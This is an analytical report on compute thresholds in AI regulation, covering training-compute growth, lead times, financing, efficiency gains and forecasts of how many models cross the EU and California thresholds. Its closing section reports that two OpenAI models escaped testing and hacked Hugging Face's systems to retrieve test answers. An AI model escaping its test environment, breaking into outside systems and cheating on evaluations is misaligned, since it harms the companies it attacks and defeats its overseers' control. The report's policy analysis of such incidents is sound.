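Developers can also compensate by using more chips. Epoch AI thinks they could build clusters faster, add new chips to a run that has already begun, or spread a run over several clusters. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters because no single cluster had enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, whom Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*.

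### Longer lead times

Larger numbers of chips take longer to bring into use. Epoch AI's 2025 article *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that this will slow the growth of developers' computing capacity.

A thousandfold increase in training compute would cost at least a thousand times as much, and nobody knows how much revenue it would bring in. Investors are therefore likely to fund increases of perhaps tenfold at a time, waiting to see how much each new model earns on the market before deciding on the next increase.

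How long each step up in training compute takes depends on the lead time, the time between planning a project and releasing the model. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but it has to build a data centre for a few hundred thousand, and at some larger scale chip makers have to build new factories.

| Investment in compute | What it requires | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
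| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

The article concludes that each tenfold increase adds about a year to the lead time, so investors wait longer to see the results of each increase, and these delays accumulate. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing about 2.2 times a year. At a constant rate, it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but with the delays it would take until about 2035.

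Epoch AI applies the argument to a developer's whole stock of chips. A single training run uses only a fraction of that stock, so runs can grow faster than the stock if the developer devotes a larger share of it to each one. Epoch AI expects that training compute could still grow fivefold a year this way for another one or two years. After that, runs could grow only as fast as the stock.

The argument is weaker if investors can learn what a model is worth before its release, for instance from benchmarks that predict revenue better than today's do. Shorter lead times would also weaken it, and xAI has shown that they are possible by building its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size usually takes one to two years. The paper expresses confidence in the direction of the effect, but considers it plausible that the effect is only half as large as estimated.

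So far, spending has grown faster than forecast. OpenAI plans to spend about 3 times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, rather than the forecast 2.2 times. Anthropic's spending has grown even faster, from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Investors evidently paid for each step before seeing the full results of the previous one.

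The evidence from data centre construction is more mixed. The 2025 article projected that Meta's Hyperion data centre would arrive in late 2029 or 2030. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about two years earlier. But Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, and Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger until the second half of 2027. On the trend since 2024, the largest site's capacity would have more than quadrupled in those 15 months. Epoch AI expects the largest sites to return to the trend when Hyperion and another very large site open around the end of 2027, but large construction projects are more often late than early.

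### Money and power

The largest developers plan to spend far more on computing than they earn, so lenders could end the growth before any physical limit does. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines this possibility for Anthropic. The company announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Within months, lenders had committed almost all of the $50 billion.

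A company created for this purpose borrows about $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders provided the other $4.5 billion without that protection, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on most of the protected debt. Another $15.2 billion of debt, partially guaranteed by Google, finances five data centres. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but the arrangement depends on Broadcom and Google, which can take on only a limited amount of risk.

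The limit is closer for the industry as a whole. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) puts the largest cloud companies' investment at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI expects total AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. This investment already takes up most of the operating profits of the companies leading the expansion, and a few more years of rapid growth would make it larger than any industry has sustained. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding cannot support the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it estimates that repeating this decade's increase in pre-training compute would take until about 2050.

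Such success is conceivable given how quickly revenue has grown. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026.

Electricity has so far been less of an obstacle than some people expected. *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forecast from before GPT-5's release, pointed out that 250,000 chips would need about 250 megawatts, more than the capacity of the largest data centre its author could find. The author first gave the slowdown a probability of 33%, then cut it to 15% after a reader argued that developers could train across several sites. Companies have since built much larger single sites, such as the New Carlisle data centre, whose capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts is more than four times what the forecast said 250,000 chips would need.

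According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Computing capacity has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips perform more operations with the same energy. OpenAI's total power capacity tripled in both 2024 and 2025 and reached 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI forecasts internally that it will have capacity in the "low double digits" of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth would slow only slightly, to about 2.5 times a year. Large American power plants have taken two to six years to build, so companies have to secure the power for 2028 and 2029 now.

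Supplies of chips and text did not seem to rule out much larger runs either when Epoch AI examined them in 2024. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that by 2030 there could be enough chips for a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range of 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. If training compute grew 5 times a year from Grok 4, it would reach the central estimate in early 2030. The indexed web contains about 500 trillion words, more than 30 times the 15.6 trillion tokens Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, though much of that text is of poor quality.

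### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A developer may also decide that its chips have better uses than a larger training run. OpenAI's earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. But GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5 had a few months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025).

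The main reason was a change in post-training. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, OpenAI and others found reinforcement learning techniques that made additional post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimates that models trained with these techniques could reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training compute. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could instead need $20 million and $2 million. The estimate is rough and based on limited data, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

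This explains how OpenAI could get by with a smaller run, but not why it didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, which would presumably have been better still. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because post-training a larger model takes more experiments, more computation for each experiment, and training tasks that OpenAI had not yet collected. Meanwhile, Anthropic was winning customers among programmers. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says OpenAI was alarmed that GPT-4.5 seemed worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

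The number of available chips mattered too. Transformer calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue the earlier pattern. At 40% utilisation, that would take about 320,000 H100-equivalents running for three months. OpenAI had about 386,000 at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), so such a run in early 2025 would have left little for research and customers. A year later the company had 1.7 million, and the same run would have needed less than a fifth.

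GPT-5's final training run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but the underlying numbers are weak. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, while $200 million would buy about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. There is no precise public estimate for GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research and development compute was rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

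Epoch AI did not expect this to last. Developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. Once post-training uses as much compute as pre-training, tripling it nearly doubles the compute for the whole run, so further gains from post-training require much more total compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected post-training to reach that size within about a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

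### Why Grok 4 still holds the record

If training compute had grown by a factor of 4 to 6 a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest run would have reached 2.5 to 4 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. If no training run had used more compute than Grok 4's by then, average growth since GPT-3 would have fallen from a factor of 4.2 a year to about 3.2. Growth had already weakened by the time Grok 4 appeared, since xAI had used almost as much compute for Grok-3, which it released in February 2025.

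A shortage of chips cannot explain a pause that continued through 2026. New Carlisle has had about 700,000 H100-equivalents since March, enough to perform 3 × 10^27 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilisation. Colossus 2 could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) calculated in December 2025 that the largest site could already perform more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's each month, which together would use nearly as much compute as Grok 4's training run.

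Secrecy is a better explanation, at least for 2026. Researchers could estimate the Grok models' training compute fairly well because xAI and Elon Musk had talked about the cluster and the training time. Other developers say much less. In March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was training what he expected to be the best model in the world at its data centre in Abilene, Texas. *GPT 6*, a page of collected information about the model, takes this to be GPT-6 but gives no compute figure. Epoch AI estimates the site's capacity at 250,000 H100-equivalents that March and twice as much in May. If OpenAI had used all of the March capacity at 40% utilisation, it would have passed Grok 4's total training compute in 58 days. A record run was therefore possible there, but Altman didn't say how many of the chips were training the model or for how long.

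No public estimate comparable to the one for Grok 4 seems to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, the newest model families from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so any of them could hold the record without the public knowing. Of the three companies, only Anthropic has hinted at the size of its training runs, and its statements suggest smaller ones. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) reported that Anthropic told him in March 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model but that future models would be "much bigger". In December 2026 McCandlish said that most of that year's Claude models were still below 10^26 FLOP.

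The largest training runs most likely did stop growing for part of 2025, when developers found a cheaper way to improve their models and had other uses for their chips. The public evidence doesn't support a firm conclusion about 2026. It is consistent with either a run several times the size of Grok 4's or a second year without a new record.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

OpenAI's chips could have performed about 10^28 operations in 2025 at 40% utilisation, roughly 20 times as many as training Grok 4 took. OpenAI used most of that capacity for purposes other than training the models it released.

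Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and development, which had a larger share in 2024. Final training runs were only a small part of research and development compute at the three companies covered in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final runs for released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

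The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.AI, are much smaller Chinese developers that had to disclose their spending when they went public in January 2026. Final runs accounted for 22.6% of MiniMax's research and development compute and 12.3% of Z.AI's. Denain and Wu had expected higher shares than at OpenAI, since a company that follows others can skip some experiments. Only MiniMax fits this expectation, and its figure includes a rough guess for one large video model. Without that model, its share is about 12%.

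These are shares of spending. Experiments use chips less fully than a large planned run does, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of computing operations than of spending.

If final runs still made up a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2025, they took about 5% of all the compute the company used. OpenAI could then have made its runs 5 times as large without adding chips, by raising that share to 25%. Stopping all other work would have allowed a 20-fold increase at most, less than two years of growth at the old rate. This is consistent with Epoch AI's view that developers can delay the effect of longer lead times by one or two years.

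Chips used for training can't serve customers at the same time. Axios reports, citing a source familiar with the matter, that Anthropic schedules training around peak demand. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for inference was growing much faster than supply. When a company can sell almost all the inference it can provide, each month of a very large training run costs it lost revenue as well as rent for the chips. High inference prices therefore favour smaller models and shorter runs, even at companies that could easily afford the largest run to date.

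Reinforcement learning also makes the comparison harder, because the public usually cannot find out how much of it a developer used. Some of the missing growth could also be in large models that developers train mainly to produce synthetic data for smaller ones, which Epoch AI mentions as a borderline case.

### Growth in total AI compute

The world's AI computing capacity is still growing, regardless of what has happened to the largest training run. The available growth rates measure different things, and several are lower than the familiar figure of 5 times a year.

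| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× (range 4–6×) | Since 2020, with little data after early 2025 |
| Largest training run with a public estimate | None by September 2026 | Since July 2025 |
| OpenAI's computing capacity | About 4× | 2024 and 2025 |
| Computing capacity of the largest data centre | 3.3× (range 2.3–5.1×) | Since August 2024 |
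| World stock of AI computing capacity | About 3× | 2025 |
| New capacity added each quarter | About 2.5× | Since 2024 |

Growth in additions to the world's computing capacity slowed from about 6 times in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, to about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which did not appear in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July 2026.

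Training runs cannot grow 5 times a year for long while the stock of chips grows 3 times a year. For several years, the difference came from longer runs and from a few developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of working capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if their capacity quadruples every year while the world's triples, their share would rise from 20% to 40% in two and a half years and to about 80% in five. If Google, Meta and xAI expand at a similar pace, the remaining capacity will run out sooner.

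After that, the leading developers could grow only as fast as the whole industry. To keep quadrupling their capacity, they would need worldwide investment to more than double every year from around $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. Otherwise their growth would slow towards the end of the decade. Even if investment stayed constant, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, and a developer could still set a new record by diverting chips from experiments and customers.

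## What happens to a fixed threshold as growth slows and training becomes more efficient?

Even if the largest training runs stopped growing, more developers could reach a fixed threshold as computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. Training methods also improve, so a model below the threshold can eventually do what once required a model above it.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe how the cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The falling cost has an "access effect", in which more developers can afford a given level of performance, and a "performance effect", in which each developer gets a better model for the same money. The developers with the largest budgets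 benefit too, so they tend to reach new capabilities first and stay ahead while older ones spread. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to spread in the same way.

Cheaper chips and better training methods both lower the cost of training, but only cheaper chips bring more developers above a threshold measured in FLOP. Better methods make models on both sides of the threshold more capable.

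### Cheaper chips and larger budgets

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips has grown by an average of about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips.

At the average rate, the cost of a fixed amount of computation falls tenfold in 5.8 years. The older estimate in Heim and Koessler's paper implies seven years. At the faster rate, the 10^26 FLOP that cost about $205 million to rent in November 2026 would cost about $20 million in 2032. But rental prices follow this trend only loosely. For example, they rose in early 2026.

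Larger budgets have contributed more to the growth in training compute than cheaper chips have. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training frontier models has grown 3.5-fold a year. Cheaper chips add a 1.49-fold annual gain, and multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the fivefold annual growth in training compute.

### How quickly training methods improve

The most useful measure for a threshold is catch-up, the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher for MIRI, the research institute where Barnett works, distinguishes this from frontier progress, the improvement that better methods would bring to the best models if compute stayed the same. Catch-up can be faster because followers can distil an existing model and copy methods that have already worked.

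The older figure of 3 times a year comes from a 2024 paper by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues on language-model pre-training between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter article by Anson Ho, gives a range of 1.5 to 64 times for that estimate using updated data. Ho also accepts a serious criticism of the paper, that it assumed all developers had equally good methods at any given time.

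Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried another approach. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, then modelled capability as:

**capability = k × ln(training compute) + b**

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each generation of Meta's Llama family, since these share the same methods. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

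The result depends heavily on which Llama generation is used to set k. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4, Llama 3.1 gives a factor of 20, and the full range is 1 to 50.

Scher measured catch-up more directly by grouping models from 2023 to 2025 by capability and tracking the smallest amount of training compute that had reached each level. The median improvement across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Individual levels ranged from 2-fold to roughly 30,000-fold, which a commenter on the full version of the post took as a sign that the method is unreliable. The commenter also suspected that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks. But they thought 3-fold a year was too low for catch-up, and predicted that the compute needed for one benchmark score would fall about 13-fold in the year to September 2026. Scher forecasts a 20-fold improvement a year,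 with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

After reviewing these studies, Ho gives a best guess in the Epoch AI article that training efficiency, including post-training, improves tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. He attributes much of the gain to better data, including synthetic data. Distillation also contributes. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute.

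The falling price of running AI models is a separate trend from gains in training efficiency. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year over the past three years, including the effect of cheaper hardware. *The Price of Progress*, a 2025 paper by Gundlach and colleagues, estimates a fall of about 3-fold a year for openly available models after removing hardware gains, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

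### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these training estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and small Transformers, the design behind most current language models.

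The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers extrapolated this growing gap to the larger training runs of 2023 and added the gains from other improvements. They estimated that training methods had become 3,360 times as efficient since 2012, a factor of about 2.1 per year.

The switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data account for 88% of that gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both changes save proportionally more compute in larger runs. The other improvements the researchers tested, such as better ways of adjusting the parameters, together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

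If this is right, the historical rate of efficiency gains overstates how quickly a given capability becomes achievable below a fixed threshold, because part of the measured progress came from applying the same few inventions to ever larger runs. A developer that stays at 10^25 FLOP gets a one-time benefit from the Transformer at that scale, which does not grow over time.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies this argument to a treaty limit on training compute. Using figures from an earlier version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, it calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months for runs held at 10^18 FLOP, compared with every 7 months when runs were growing. A limit would therefore last longer than it would if efficiency tripled each year, as is usually estimated.

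However, the LSTM experiments stopped below 10^17 FLOP, so the researchers had to extrapolate their results about 100,000-fold to reach the runs of 2023. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and only roughly estimates the gains from better data. Epoch AI notes that models improved a great deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and better data explains this more easily than scale does. The rate of catch-up today therefore seems more likely to be above 3 times a year than below it, but the evidence is too weak to choose between 3 and 10.

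Slower growth in compute could also slow the improvement of methods. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method that helps mainly at large scale may look unremarkable in a small experiment, so researchers with less compute could miss it.

### How long does a tenfold difference last?

At a constant rate of improvement, the time until 10^25 FLOP buys what 10^26 FLOP buys now is:

**years = 1 ÷ log₁₀(annual factor)**

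| Estimate of algorithmic efficiency | Gain per year | Range | Time for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | None given | 3.1 years |
| Ho and Besiroglu's 2024 paper | 3× | 1.5–64× | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10× | 2–50× | 1 year |
| MIRI, forecast | 20× | 2–200× | 9 months |

By the same formula, a developer needs 1.4 years to get from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP if its training compute grows fivefold each year, and 3.3 years if it doubles each year. Slower growth therefore means it will take longer before many developers are above the higher threshold.

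Slower growth in training compute has a less welcome effect below a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer trains with 10^25 FLOP and wants to match a model that took 10^26, while training methods become 3 times as efficient each year. The developer's effective compute then grows each year by the growth factor of its training compute multiplied by 3.

| Growth of the developer's compute | Matches the 10^26 model after | Training compute at that point | Reaches 10^26 FLOP after |
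|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 10 months | 3.9 × 10^25 | 17 months |
| 2× a year | 15 months | 2.4 × 10^25 | 40 months |
| None | 25 months | 10^25 | Never |

The developer has a matching model for about 7 months before it crosses California's threshold if growth is fast, and for about two years if growth is slow. If the slowdown also reduced the improvement in methods to 2.1 times a year, the period would still last 21 months. A slowdown therefore means regulators supervise fewer models above 10^26 FLOP, but equally capable models stay outside the law for longer.

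### How many models will cross each threshold?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above each threshold through 2028. They start with the world's total AI compute and assume it grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a forecast of 3.4 and a historical rate of 6.3. They then assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

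Next, they divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, roughly 90% of each year's training compute typically went to models within a factor of 10 of that year's largest. They assume that this pattern continues and that the largest model takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. They run the simulation 1,000 times with different values to get the ranges in the table.

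| Median forecast (90% range) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10^25 FLOP | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| All models so far above 10^26 FLOP | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| All models so far above 10^27 FLOP | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| New models that year within a factor of 10 of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

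The last row describes a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run so far. The number of models above it stays at 14 to 16 a year, while the counts for fixed thresholds keep rising. The table exaggerates this difference because the first three rows are cumulative, while the last row counts only new models. Based on the medians, about 48 new models would exceed 10^25 FLOP in 2028, while 15 would exceed the relative threshold.

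Kumar and Manning checked their method against the years 2020 to 2023, and the true counts fell within all their ranges. This is a weak test, because they had used data from those years to build the model.

Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, plus 22 uncertain cases. The forecast for the end of that year was 32 to 64, so the count was on track. Public estimates put only three models above 10^26 FLOP by July 2025. That is the bottom of the forecast range for the end of the year, but models without public estimates could raise the count.

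The forecast of 12 to 38 models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026 now looks more doubtful than the one for 10^25, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 and no known training run has used more compute than Grok 4's. Epoch AI's median forecast was about 30 models by the start of 2027, with 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. By 2030 it expected 235, with a range of 61 to 528 across the scenarios. The median scenario assumes that the compute used in the largest run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 each year, helped by a $200 billion computing cluster in 2030.

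Kumar and Manning's assumption about total compute may also be too high. The world's stock of AI computing capacity about tripled in 2025. If the compute used for AI tripled each year from 2024 to 2028, the 2028 total would be less than a third of what they assume.

The number of models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can grow without new record training runs. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4 would be enough to train 20 models at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP each. If developers stop setting records because they prefer to train more, smaller models, the number above the EU threshold could grow even faster.

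The number of models subject to legal duties will differ from these forecasts because some developers will never offer their models in the EU and the data include only prominent models. Kumar and Manning also worried about companies that modify other developers' models, but the EU's later guidelines exempt most of these companies.

### When the leaders slow down and others do not

A relative threshold covers a steady number of developers only if leaders and followers grow at similar rates. Suppose the threshold is a tenth of the largest known training run, Grok 4's, which puts it at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A smaller developer now trains with 10^25 FLOP and triples its training compute every year. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, the developer never reaches the threshold. If the largest run doubles every year, the developer reaches it in about 4 years, and if the largest run stops growing,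 in a year and a half. Once the largest run stops growing, a relative threshold works like a fixed one, and more developers cross it as their own runs grow.

A single unusually large run causes the opposite problem. Before Grok-3, the largest run on Epoch AI's list was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at a tenth of the record would have been 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 would have raised it to 4.6 × 10^25. All 25 models on the list with numerical estimates are above the first value, but only six are above the second. GPT-4o is among those that would have fallen below the threshold, although nothing about it had changed.

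The regulator also has to know the size of the largest run. Since mid-2025, the leading developers have mostly kept this secret, so the regulator would need confidential reports from all of them. Publishing a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would then reveal that run's size to competitors.

### Raising it, lowering it or letting it move

Whether a threshold should rise or fall depends on what it is meant to keep constant. The EU adopted its threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 2024, when the largest known training run used five times that much compute. Two years later, different aims would have required very different thresholds.

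| What stays constant | Threshold in mid-2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The cost of reaching it, with chips 1.49× better value each year | 2.2 × 10^25 |
| The capability it represents, with methods improving 3× a year | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| The capability it represents, with methods improving 10× a year | 10^23 |
| Its distance from the largest known run | 10^26 |

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower a compute threshold and to raise it. More efficient methods are a reason to lower it. Regulators might raise it if models just above it turn out to pose little risk, or if it begins to burden companies that have few resources. Heim and Koessler say regulators should also consider how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can cope with attacks.

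**Raising the threshold** keeps the regulator's work manageable and creates few legal difficulties, because nobody takes on new duties. But raising it to 10^26 FLOP would release at least 23 of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list from the presumption of systemic risk. As training methods improve, developers could also train increasingly capable models just below the new threshold.

**Lowering the threshold** restores coverage of capable models but also covers many ordinary ones. According to Epoch AI, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and fewer than half of them were notable enough for its main database. At November 2026 rental prices, 10^24 FLOP costs only about $2 million, so the law would reach universities and small companies. It could also impose duties on developers that had planned their runs to stay below the old threshold, unless lawmakers gave them time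 to adapt. Lowering the threshold may still be the only option for the kind of international ban that Barnett describes.

A relative threshold needs no new political decision each time the frontier moves, but it makes planning harder. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time, based on the largest model at the start of the period. Since the record can only rise, another developer's training run would not move a developer from below the threshold to above it. However, a developer just above the threshold could prepare for duties that no longer applied when its model was ready.

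The relative threshold is also poorly suited to capabilities that remain dangerous after they spread. It covers the developers most likely to discover such a capability first, but not those who reproduce it later with less compute. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks for a time. They want governments to use that time to prepare defences, because weaker developers will eventually have the same capabilities.

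Legal certainty is the main argument for keeping a published number. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, criticise compute as a measure of risk, but they warn that a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. A fixed number can also distort decisions. For example, a developer might cut training short to stay below it and release a less reliable model.

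The European Commission can exempt a model above the EU's threshold or designate one below it. This improves coverage but gives developers near the threshold less certainty, because their obligations depend partly on the Commission's judgement.

Regulators could also attach lighter duties to a low threshold and stricter ones to a higher threshold. The EU already does this with its thresholds of 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. A US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, which took effect in January 2025, uses the same two numbers. According to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, the rule requires investors to notify the Treasury of certain deals involving AI systems trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. It prohibits certain deals involving systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, or more than 10^24 if the systems are trained mainly on biological sequences.

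## Do the most capable and most dangerous models still use the most training compute?

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of that year's Claude models had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家. He said outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms rather than to extra compute alone. He acknowledged that publishing the figure would put Anthropic at some competitive disadvantage, but thought the policy question mattered more.

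If the figure is right, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP misses some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover.

### What the disclosure leaves open

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no accounting method. backslashN reports that the figure includes post-training, so it cannot be leaving out a large amount of compute for reinforcement learning. It might be leaving out a large amount used to generate non-public synthetic data, which the EU counts and California's law does not mention. A model at 9 × 10^25 FLOP by one method could therefore be above 10^26 by the other. This matters less for the models that McCandlish said were well below the threshold.

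In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov names Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, as possible exceptions. He expects that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold. These are an outsider's guesses. Nesov earlier estimated the initial training of the Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and he now uses a figure about a quarter as large.

Nesov also suggests that Opus 4.8 may have learned partly from Mythos 5 through distillation. If so, its own compute total, which is below 10^26, leaves out the larger run that helped produce it.

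The disclosure shows that a model can advance the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP, but a developer's best model may still usually be its largest. Nesov gives an example in which Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and newer methods have since cut the compute needed for the same capability to a third. Matching Fable 5.0 would then still take about 10^26 FLOP, so a model that did so would fall only just below the threshold.

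### The Hugging Face incident and California's response

In July 2026 two OpenAI models, one already public and the other unreleased, escaped from testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. According to a California State Assembly committee document, they entered parts of Hugging Face's production infrastructure to retrieve answers, apparently to the test they were taking. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July and reached accounts on several other online services before Hugging Face noticed.

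California said that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames the compute threshold, but another possible reason is that SB 53 requires reports only on "critical safety incidents". Under the law's definition, losing control of a frontier model counts only if somebody dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A break-in that injured nobody could therefore fail to qualify, however much compute the model had used.

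McCandlish's explanation may be correct, but he says that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, argues that Governor Newsom should have signed SB 1047. That bill had the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so it would also have missed the two OpenAI models if they were below the threshold. Wiener's argument makes more sense if the problem was the narrow definition of an incident.

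Broadening that definition would help only if the models were also large enough to meet the compute threshold, and lowering the threshold would not fix the definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

On 18 November California published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommendations that the state's Government Operations Agency developed with four outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main recommendations and refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

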